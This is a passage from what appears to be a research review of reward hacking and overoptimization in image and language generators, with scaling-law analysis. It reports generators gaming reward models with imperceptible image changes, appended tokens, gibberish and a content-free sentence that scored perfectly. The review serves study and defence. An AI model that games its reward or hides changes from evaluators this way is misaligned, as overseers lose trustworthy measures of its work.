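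This shows that gradient training can lead a generator to make invisible changes without anyone asking for them, as premise 4 claims. But hiding was easier here than in reward optimization for two reasons. The sending and receiving networks learned their code together, whereas a reward model is usually frozen, so the generator has to find weaknesses the reward model already has. CycleGAN was also under constant pressure to produce realistic maps, which served the same purpose as the bound ρ in the definition of an adversarial example.

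If that pressure made the signal faint, developers could cause a similar effect by penalizing visible faults. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* includes a penalty for reward-hacking behaviours that its developers had observed. Once the visible tricks are penalized, a model might be left with raising its score through changes that nobody sees. This is speculation, and no experiment on reward-trained diffusion models has shown it.

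### What the latent and the decoder let through

CycleGAN generates pixels directly, while Stable Diffusion generates a latent of 16,384 numbers, which a decoder turns into a 512 × 512 picture. Reward training normally leaves the decoder fixed, so the generator can change only the latent, and the decoder determines what each change looks like.

For small changes, we can estimate how much this restricts an optimizer. If the latent changes by v, the picture changes by about A · v, where A is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, with 786,432 rows and 16,384 columns. These changes span at most 16,384 dimensions, one for every 48 dimensions of pixel space. If the reward's derivative has no particular tendency to point into or away from this space, the best reachable change would raise the score by √(1/48), or about 14%, as much as the best unrestricted change of the same length. That is still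 128 times the effect of a typical random change, compared with 887 times for the best unrestricted change.

By this simple arithmetic, the bottleneck weakens the attack by a factor of about seven but does not remove it. The assumption behind the estimate may be wrong in either direction. The decoder learned to draw natural pictures, and adversarial changes tend to point away from natural pictures, so the decoder may produce a smaller share of those changes than assumed. On the other hand, reward models usually shrink a picture before scoring it, which already discards the finest patterns. The decoder can also produce fine detail. Black and colleagues' generator, for example, filled its pictures with noise when it was rewarded for large files.

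Experiments that search through a generator for one picture at a time show that the generator doesn't filter out every adversarial picture. *FuseDream* optimized the plain CLIP score over the inputs of a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, and got adversarial pictures. It avoided them by averaging the score over altered copies of each picture. Ganz and Elad ran a similar search with VQGAN, whose decoder also turns a compact code into a picture. Without altered copies, raising the ordinary CLIP score gave meaningless pictures, while their robust CLIP gave recognizable ones. They found signs of the same problem with CLIPDraw, which can only adjust a set of curves. CLIP was highly confident that the drawings matched the prompts, although the drawings had barely changed.

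Asked to add sunglasses to a picture, *FASTER* (2026), a method for editing pictures under a reward, raised the CLIP score from 0.223 to 0.356 without adding any. With a different objective that describes the edit, the sunglasses did appear, but the CLIP score was only 0.271. *FASTER* also tested optimizing for ImageReward at different strengths. The strongest setting gained little ImageReward over moderate ones, while HPSv2, the CLIP score and the aesthetic score all got worse as the optimization went on.

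Restricting which changes an optimizer can make affects the result. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) adjusted a picture to match the caption "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed" according to CLIP. Changing the pixels directly at full resolution produced what looked to humans like pure noise. With the same scoring principle and basic search, adding random noise during the optimization brought out a glimpse of structure because it changed which kinds of pattern could succeed.

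### Changing only the noise

A stricter test of the filter would leave the generator's weights alone and ask how high the score can go by choosing its random inputs. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. If M is the whole sampling process and z the noise that goes into it, they solve

max over z of r( M(z) )

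by following the derivative back to z. They optimize both the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each of 50 denoising steps, since this raised the reward faster than changing the starting noise alone. That gives the optimizer more than 800,000 numbers to adjust for a single picture, although the result still passes through one latent and the decoder.

Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the reward model is undertrained, and the optimized pictures score highly but are hard to tell apart from the generator's ordinary output. This kind matches premise 3 more closely, but they study the second, in which the optimized pictures fall outside the range of what the original generator produces. In their demonstration, they rewarded average brightness on the prompt "black duck", and after 50 steps of optimization the duck was white.

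They trace this to noise that the generator would almost never draw. Large arrays of noise from a standard normal distribution have surprisingly regular properties. For example, an array of 16,384 numbers nearly always has a Euclidean length between 126 and 130, so an array of zeros practically never occurs, even though zero is the most likely value for each number. The network was not trained on such inputs, and its errors on them can be large.

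To detect improbable noise, they cut z into m short pieces zᵢ of k numbers each, with k = 2 in practice. They then measure how far the average piece is from zero:

M₁ = ‖ (z₁ + … + zₘ) / m ‖

For true random noise, the probability that M₁ is at least this large is no more than

p₁ = 2 · exp( −m · M₁² / (2k) )

or 1 if the formula gives more. If every number in a starting array were just 0.05 too high, M₁ would be about 0.07 and p₁ about 1 in 14,000. A second bound, p₂, does the same for the variances of the numbers and the correlations between them. An optimizer could still hide a pattern in pairs of numbers that don't sit next to each other, so they shuffle the array 100 times at random and take the lowest probability found. Shuffling makes no difference to true random noise.

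To prevent this, they add the logarithms of p₁ and p₂, averaged over shuffles, to the reward, which penalizes improbable noise. They tested the penalty over 1,000 random seeds on tasks where the reward conflicted with the prompt, favouring bright pictures for prompts such as "black rabbit" and dark ones for prompts such as "white chicken". With the penalty, the reward rose a little more slowly, but the pictures matched their prompts much better. Stopping the unpenalized version early did not work as well, and even at equal reward its animals were more often the wrong colour.

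With the learned rewards (the aesthetics predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore), optimizing without the penalty made the noise improbable much more slowly, so these rewards put less pressure on the generator to leave its usual range. The penalty still stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from falling while the aesthetic score rose. The table gives the results with the penalty. Each score comes from optimizing that score, and DDPO and AlignProp train the generator's weights instead of optimizing the noise.

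| Method | Time | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2 seconds per picture | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| DDPO | about 56 hours of training | 7.18 | 0.287 | – |
| AlignProp | about 12 hours of training | 8.94 | 0.330 | – |
| Noise optimization | 1 minute per picture | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| Noise optimization | 10 minutes per picture | 10.68 | 0.354 | 25.16 |

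The aesthetic predictor learned from ratings between 1 and 10, so a score of 10.68 is higher than any rating a person could have given. The score reached this meaningless value even though the generator had not changed and the penalty had kept the noise looking ordinary. The penalty guards against errors in the generator but not in the reward model. It also checks only averages, variances and correlations, and noise can pass these checks and still be a combination that the sampler would never have drawn by chance.

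The noise experiments also suggest that an optimizer can do better by staying among pictures that the generator can make. For rewards without usable derivatives, Tang and colleagues estimated the derivative from scores alone, either by adding random noise to the pixels or by slightly changing the generator's input noise and generating new pictures. With the same time budget, the second method was much faster. The first worked poorly on the aesthetics predictor, which they attributed to the predictor working only on real images.

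## Reward hacking when outputs are discrete

The argument about images and text combines two differences that can occur separately. One is whether the generator emits continuous values or tokens, and the other is whether the optimizer uses the reward's derivative or only its value. If continuous outputs or derivatives were the main cause of reward hacking, it should be rare or mild when the generator emits tokens and the optimizer uses only the reward's value.

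Experiments on Stable Diffusion cover the two combinations with continuous outputs, and three other studies cover the two with discrete outputs. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used the derivative of a text reward model to find tokens that raise its score. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked text reward models using only their scores. Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning on several image rewards to train Janus-Pro, which generates images as tokens.

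| Output | Optimizer uses the reward's derivative | Optimizer uses only the reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous values | Stable Diffusion 2, trained on ImageReward with ReFL and DRaFT: over-detailed pictures with high-frequency noise | Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on the aesthetics predictor with PPO: pictures stop matching their prompts |
| Tokens | Tiwari and colleagues: 100 added tokens raise the average score of flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 | Zhang and colleagues: gibberish scores higher than good answers. Hong and colleagues: pictures with distorted or duplicated objects score well |

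Reward hacking occurs in all four combinations, so it requires neither continuous outputs nor derivatives. The table can't show where it is worst, because the reward models and judges differ from cell to cell, and because the two text experiments are deliberate attacks while the image experiments are ordinary training runs.

### One text reward model with and without the token constraint

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually to a mathematics problem, instead of only the finished answer. The smallest one that Tiwari and colleagues attacked, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, estimates at every step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the score for the whole solution. They took flawed solutions to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, and added material at the end,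 using the reward's derivative to choose the material that raised the average score most.

In the continuous version, the extra material was a single embedding vector that could take any values, including values that match no token. It raised the average score substantially, but Tiwari and colleagues show the result as a plot and don't state the size of the gain. In the discrete version, a penalty that grew during the search pushed every added vector towards a real token. The table gives the average scores for eight solutions to problems from 2024. For the Qwen model, the tokens went between the question and the solution.

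| Added tokens | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Skywork, 7 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |

On the smallest model, one token added only 0.05 to the score, while one unconstrained vector produced a large gain. So the token constraint weakened the attack at a given length, as one would expect from Fort's bit count. But 100 tokens still brought the score close to the maximum of 1. The same tokens also raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions to problems from 2025, which the search had not used. In this respect they resemble a universal perturbation for images.

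However, the added tokens don't resemble a small change, because anyone reading the solution would see them. They were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The reader would still think the solution was wrong, so the gold reward stays the same while the proxy reward quadruples.

The attack did much worse on the two larger models. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the larger Skywork model is partly robust and that the Qwen model resists optimization entirely. A poor search could also explain these results, since 100 tokens did no better than 50 with the larger Skywork model, and every insertion left the score below its starting value with the Qwen model.

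Searching over tokens is hard because the derivative is only approximate. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the problem for diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the gaps over several steps. According to the paper, earlier methods gave up either the reliability of the reward or the accuracy of the gradient. Its method feeds the reward model a mixture of two kinds of input, adjusted at each position.

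### Training a language model on the same rewards

Tiwari and colleagues then used two of the process reward models, the smallest Skywork model and the Qwen model, in ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME problems using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares each output's score with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt.

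With the Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while the share of correct answers fell to zero. The language model had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The reward model identifies the first wrong step and gives a solution the score of its worst step, and a text that makes no mathematical claims has no wrong step. This reward model had resisted the search with derivatives, but it was the one fooled fastest by training that used only reward values, so its resistance is little evidence of how safe it is to optimize.

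With the Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. This is clear evidence of reward hacking. It is weak evidence of overoptimization because AIME problems are very hard for a language model of this size, so accuracy had almost no room to fall.

They also asked how much of the gain depended on wording. On the 2025 problems, the untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained model's scored 0.641. When they rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average dropped to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained, but it may not reflect better reasoning, because so few answers were right.

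This looks like a text version of reward sharpness. In a separate test, rephrasing ordinary solutions hardly affected the scores, with an average change of −0.01 for the Qwen model and −0.02 for the larger Skywork model. Rephrasing the optimized solutions lowered the scores by 0.17. Training seems to have moved the language model towards wordings that lose a lot of reward when rephrased without changing the meaning. The comparison is loose, because the test on ordinary solutions used a larger reward model than the training run. But it suggests that small changes with large effects on the reward also exist in text, and that value-only training can find them.

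### High scores for gibberish

Reward models that score whole answers have similar weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues attacked one built on Meta's open language model Llama, which ranked first on the reward model benchmark RewardBench 2, and another built on Qwen. They trained a language model to raise the score, with no KL penalty and in a way that allowed its outputs to depart from readable language. They then compared its scores with those of answers written by OpenAI's GPT-5 and of random tokens. Two versions of the attack, which departed from readable language in different ways, gave these average scores on 100 prompts.

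| Text | Llama reward model | Qwen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Attack, first version | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Attack, second version | 43.78 | 14.81 |

Between 93% and 100% of the attack outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The outputs consisted of repeated code fragments and scraps of several languages, and none of the published examples answers its prompt. If the scores follow the usual loss for comparisons, a 16-point gap predicts that people would choose GPT-5's answer over the gibberish about once in 10 million cases.

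Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models don't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. The same contrast appears in images. But the linear account of adversarial examples in images, in which many small effects add up, doesn't describe these results well, because the high scores did not build up gradually. When Zhang and colleagues cut the outputs of the first version short, the Llama model's average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to above 30 when they scored all 2,048.

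The experiment shows that worthless text can get very high scores and that an optimizer can find such text without derivatives. It doesn't show that a language model in ordinary training would find it. With a KL penalty, every step away from readable language would reduce the reward, and a model that starts out writing good English rarely samples anything like these strings. In the second version, only about 1% of outputs beat GPT-5's answer before training began. The generator thus acts as a filter for text, much as the decoder and the tendency to draw natural pictures do for images.

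### How ordinary and deliberate optimization compare

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared a deliberate attack with ordinary training that goes on for too long. Consistent with the premises about images and text, they argue that language models are harder to attack, and their robustness harder to define, because language is discrete. Their attack, Adv-RM, uses only reward models' scores to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.

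An attack succeeds if the target ranks the answer above an ordinary one but a judge ranks it below. Four annotators judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each answer. The table gives the success rates for three reward models that did well on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark.

| Method | Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Nemotron, 340 billion |
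|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| Ordinary training for too long | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 83% | 79% |

In the second row, a language model was trained on the reward for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, yet it produced a bad answer with a high score only about one time in five. In a related experiment with a gold reward model as the judge, the overtrained model often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM, which searches deliberately for failures, found worse ones. One reward model gave high scores to answers without punctuation, and another to long answers with nonsense in the middle. Deliberate search can therefore greatly overstate how badly text training goes wrong in practice, and attacks on finished pictures can do the same for image training.

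Of the edits tested in these experiments, replacing words with synonyms is the closest to an imperceptible change in a text. It seldom succeeded, but an attack counted as a success only if it raised the score and the judge liked the altered answer less. A synonym that raised the score without making the judge like the answer less would count as a failure, although that is exactly what premise 3 describes. The experiment therefore shows only that such edits seldom make an answer both worse and higher-scoring.

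Bukharin and colleagues found that their attacks transferred poorly between reward models. Checking outputs with held-out reward models should therefore catch many such failures. The same kind of check would catch the invisible image changes that fooled picture-quality metrics one at a time.

### Training text reward models on their failures

The attack also provides training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each answer that had fooled the reward model with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, labelled the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

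Language models trained with the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and gentler decline. The repair barely changed accuracy on ordinary comparisons, which went from 83.3% to 84.0% on RewardBench. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 of the new pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another.

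The method looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses answers that both wrongly score highly. If both models learned from similar comparisons, the missed answers could include the most damaging ones.

Kim and Sim object that adversarial training needs many more human labels. Adv-RM avoids this problem by assuming that an answer that fools the reward model this badly is worse than an ordinary one, which is almost certainly true. The same shortcut should work for visibly bad pictures. It would fail for invisible changes, because the altered picture is as good as the original and labelling it as worse would train the reward model on a false comparison. A developer would instead have to train the reward model to score the two versions equally.

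### Pictures made of tokens

Janus-Pro provides the most direct test of whether discrete outputs protect an image generator from reward hacking. It produces 384 × 384 pixel images using a codebook of 16,384 visual tokens (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Each token covers 16 × 16 pixels, so an image takes 576 tokens.

Choosing one of 16,384 entries takes 14 bits, so the whole picture takes 8,064 bits, as many as a text of about 520 tokens. By the earlier count, the barely visible changes to a picture of this size amount to 1.8 million bits. Janus-Pro can't make most of those changes, because its smallest edit replaces a whole token. Its pictures are therefore closer to text than to ordinary images in terms of premise 1. Hong and colleagues also trained it by reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the derivative that premise 2 is about.

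Their three rewards were the Human Preference Score (HPS), the object detector Grounding DINO, and the output reward model (ORM), a fine-tuned vision-language model. Grounding DINO checks whether the requested objects are there, and ORM estimates whether the whole picture matches the prompt. They trained a separate copy of Janus-Pro on each reward, and another on HPS and Grounding DINO together, for about 3,000 steps. During training they measured eight scores, including the rewards.

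Each reward mostly raised the scores that resemble it. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that reward, but HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA (a measure of picture quality) clearly fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, while Grounding DINO and ORM fell. PickScore and two other general scores did not rise consistently under any reward. Training on the pair of rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains.

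Optimising for HPS gave the pictures garish, oversaturated colours, and optimising for the other two rewards produced simple scenes with the objects in the centre. Diffusion models behave similarly, with styles recurring under preference rewards and backgrounds disappearing under object checks. The faults depend on the reward and look alike in both kinds of generator, which suggests that the rewards cause most of them, whatever form the output takes.

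With HPS as the reward, the scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. If HPS itself collapsed along with the other scores, the cause was probably unstable training rather than overoptimization.

### Artifacts that the rewards do not notice

With every reward, including the combination, Janus-Pro drew structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues describe this as a universal form of reward hacking. They tested whether the rewards can detect such faults on the 202 pairs of clean and faulty pictures, counting a tie as half a correct answer.

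| Reward or score | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 0 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 | 0 |
| MANIQA (picture quality) | 0.39 | 0 |

None of the three training rewards favours faulty pictures on these pairs. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score, and HPS was near chance. A reward that does not respond to artifacts neither encourages nor discourages them, so they could appear as a side effect of training or remain from before. The possibility that they remain from before deserves more weight than Hong and colleagues give it. Scores from their own artifact detector did not improve meaningfully during training, as one would expect if the artifacts had been there all along. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that rates how faithful pictures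 are to reality, the smaller Janus-Pro scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 afterwards.

Hong and colleagues built that detector, ArtifactReward, from an existing vision-language model. An automatic procedure refined the question that the model answers about each picture, using only about 200 labelled examples. The detector's accuracy on the pairs was 0.80, though this may be an overestimate if some of those pictures were also used to refine the question. Adding the detector to the other rewards made the pictures more realistic in every setting. Such a large improvement from so little data suggests a gap in what the other rewards cover, which is easier to fix than a direction around every picture in which the reward changes sharply.

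The trained models also did better than the original on some tests. WISE is a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce a picture of mooncakes. GPT-4o, another language model from OpenAI, rates the pictures, with 70% of the weight on consistency with the prompt, 20% on realism and 10% on looks. The table shows the results for Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion parameters, which Hong and colleagues trained in the same way.

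| Training reward | Overall, 1 billion | Overall, 7 billion | Realism, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2783 | 0.4685 | 0.5470 |
| HPS | 0.3587 | 0.4514 | 0.4745 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.3293 | 0.4689 | 0.5170 |
| ORM | 0.3703 | 0.4852 | 0.5800 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.3787 | 0.5161 | 0.5697 |

Every reward improved the smaller model, both in realism and overall. This suggests that training made real improvements alongside the faults, rather than merely exploiting the rewards. The larger model started better and had less to gain. Training it on HPS alone made it worse overall and much less realistic, although its rating for looks rose from 0.553 to 0.653. This is the study's best evidence of overoptimization, and it disappears when Grounding DINO is added to the reward.

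Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, had already trained the larger Janus-Pro on an average of several rewards, partly to keep it from hacking any single one. In human ratings of visual quality, the model trained only on a reward for including each object with the right attributes scored 0.218, against 2.063 for the model trained on that reward together with a preference model and an object detector. T2I-CompBench, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, ranked the two the other way on its complex prompts, with 0.405 for the single reward and 0.399 for the combination. A developer choosing by that score would have picked the model whose pictures people rated much lower.

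Jiang and colleagues also saw a loss of variety in Janus-Pro, which can write a plan in words before it draws. A measure of variety fell from 6.98 to 6.26 when they trained only the drawing, but rose to 8.20 when they trained the planning too. Both the loss of variety and the gap between scores and human opinion can therefore occur with discrete outputs.

### What a matched comparison would need

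These experiments make it hard to argue that discrete outputs prevent reward hacking, but they don't show whether discrete outputs reduce it. Testing this would require two image generators of similar size and quality, trained on the same pictures, one producing visual tokens and the other continuous latents. Researchers would then train both against the same reward model, which scores finished pictures regardless of which generator made them. They would train each generator once with policy gradient and once with derivatives, using an approximation for the tokens, and people would judge pictures from several points in every run.

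One would then have to choose when to compare the runs. Stopping at the same number of steps would favour whichever method is slower. Stopping at the same KL divergence is fairer but still imperfect, because the path KL of a diffusion model is only an upper bound on the divergence between final images. For a generator that emits tokens, the divergences at each token add up exactly to the divergence between whole sequences.

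A comparison with text would still be missing. Image reward models can't score essays, so text would need a different reward model. Researchers could at best choose two models that predict human choices equally accurately on ordinary outputs.

None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. Tiwari and colleagues come closest, because they attacked the same text reward model with and without the token constraint. But they modified finished solutions instead of training a generator under both conditions, used only a handful of solutions, and compared scores without checking whether a reader would notice the change. For images, Janus-Pro was trained with HPS as the reward, and several diffusion models were trained with later versions of HPS. Those runs differ in the generator, the training data, the optimizer and the benchmarks, so a difference in how soon the pictures got worse could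 come from any of them.

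## Overoptimization curves measured on language models

Comparing images with text at the same KL divergence requires curves that show how the gold reward changes as a generator moves away from its starting point. For language models, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves with two short formulas for the gold reward as a function of the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence.

### The experiment

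The generators were OpenAI GPT-3 language models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, already trained on human-written answers to a wide range of instructions. In every pair of answers, the 6-billion-parameter gold model marked the one it scored higher as better. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and were trained on 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs, with the rest used as a test set.

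Gao and colleagues optimized against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They then shifted all scores so that the starting generator averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means the average answer is one standard deviation better than the starting generator's average.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

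For PPO, one has to estimate the KL divergence from the probabilities of sampled answers. For best-of-n, it depends only on n. Suppose no two outputs have the same score, and take an output that scores higher than a fraction u of the original generator's outputs. It wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-n makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winners:

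log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The reward model only ranks outputs, so selecting on random scores gives the same KL divergence as selecting on perfect ones.

Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that for language models it is an upper bound. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the generator is very unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws. This is a reasonable assumption for long answers, but not for one-word answers with n in the thousands. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language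 Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the formula is exact under conditions that include infinitely many possible outputs and continuously distributed scores. Generators with continuous outputs come closer to meeting these conditions than language models do.

### The two formulas

For best-of-n, the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

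The constants α and β have different values for the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, α is the gold reward gained per unit of distance at the start, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks with further optimization.

The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues suggest that α is lower than the proxy score's slope because some of the optimization selects on noise. They attribute β mostly to extrapolation, as the generator moves towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training comparisons. Both explanations are interpretations of the fitted curves, since no experiment separated the two causes.

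The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. It then predicted the gold rewards well up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This extension is smaller than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from the early part of the runs to the rest, but the researchers had already seen the full data when they chose it.

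### A worked example

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the derivative of R is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about n = 1,400. The gold reward at the peak is α²/(4β) = 1.25.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.83 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
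| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Taking the best of 16 answers already gets almost 80% of the maximum gain. The curve is so flat near its peak that any n between about 150 and 22,000 gives a gold reward within 4% of the maximum. The gold reward returns to 0 only at d = 5, which corresponds to the best of roughly 200 billion answers. With these values, a developer using best-of-n would waste a lot of computing long before doing much harm.

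Halving β to 0.1 doubles the peak gold reward to 2.5 and moves it to 25 nats, four times the KL divergence.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.8. If β were 1/3, the peak would be at 55 nats. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, a small error in estimating β causes a large error in choosing when to stop.

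### What changes α and β

Larger reward models have a smaller β under both methods, so the gold reward peaks higher and after more optimization. For best-of-n, α and β both change roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single α fits every size, and only β changes.

Training reward models on more comparisons also helps, although α and β do not follow a clean trend as the amount of data grows. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not.

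The larger of the two generators started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The curve thus seems to depend more on the reward model than on the generator, at least for these two sizes.

A KL penalty let PPO reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold reward. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

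In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the general pattern with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. They also mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because people often disagree. They trained five copies of the proxy on the same data with different random seeds and optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among them. With best-of-n up to 12,500, neither version overoptimized. With PPO, both still needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

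This suggests that much of the fall in gold reward comes from errors specific to one training run. The method would not remove errors that all five copies learned from the same data, such as a preference for a predictive but invisible feature.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training should also delay the fall. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds β · d · log k to the final gold reward. They assume that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances from each stage add together. They did not test the prediction.

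### Limits of the curves

The curves for PPO and best-of-n can't be compared at equal KL divergence. PPO needs a much larger KL divergence for the same gain in reward, partly because each PPO update starts from the previous one, while best-of-n always selects from the original generator's outputs. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although PPO eventually reaches a higher gold reward.

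A small KL divergence would also be little reassurance if training an image generator mainly made small, targeted changes that can greatly alter its behaviour without raising the KL divergence much.

The gold standard is also a reward model, so the curves leave out the difference between its scores and what people want. One published example, the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how large this difference can be. Among n = 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Between n = 100 and n = 1,000, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model can be fooled too. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

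Reward models may also be more similar to one another than they are to people, which would make the experiment a poor guide to training on human judgements. Gao and colleagues thought their generators were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the laws may break down once models can do so. This caveat matters more now because current language models are far more capable.

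### How data and KL divergence jointly limit the gain

Gao and colleagues' formulas do not show how far one should optimize for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the gold reward gained grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL divergence allowed. At first K is the limit, and the gain grows in proportion to d. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimization brings no more gain, and only more comparisons help. They help slowly, because doubling √(log M) takes M⁴ comparisons. Starting from 600, that would be about 130 billion.

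The law follows from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and comparisons are the only information about these rewards. An answer that never appears in a comparison therefore has an unknown reward.

A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-n reached at any n. They also reweighted the same answers in proportion to the exponential of their proxy scores, an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

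A straight line in √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain (R²) with exact labels, and about 95% or 96% with randomly mislabelled pairs. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, it accounted for 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

The fit is good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence that it grows as √(log M). A linear fit in log M had an R² of 0.990 in the same test, and did slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises by only 40% over the range tested. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. The answers in the test were also new to the proxies, so the gains came from generalizing, which the simplified model leaves out. The experiments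 did not include training a generator's weights.

This law levels off, while Gao and colleagues' curves fall. In the simplified model, an ideal proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average proxy and gold rewards are then equal, and neither falls as the KL budget grows. The gold reward can decline with real proxies because they are not ideal.

### Why the gain is at most σ√(2K)

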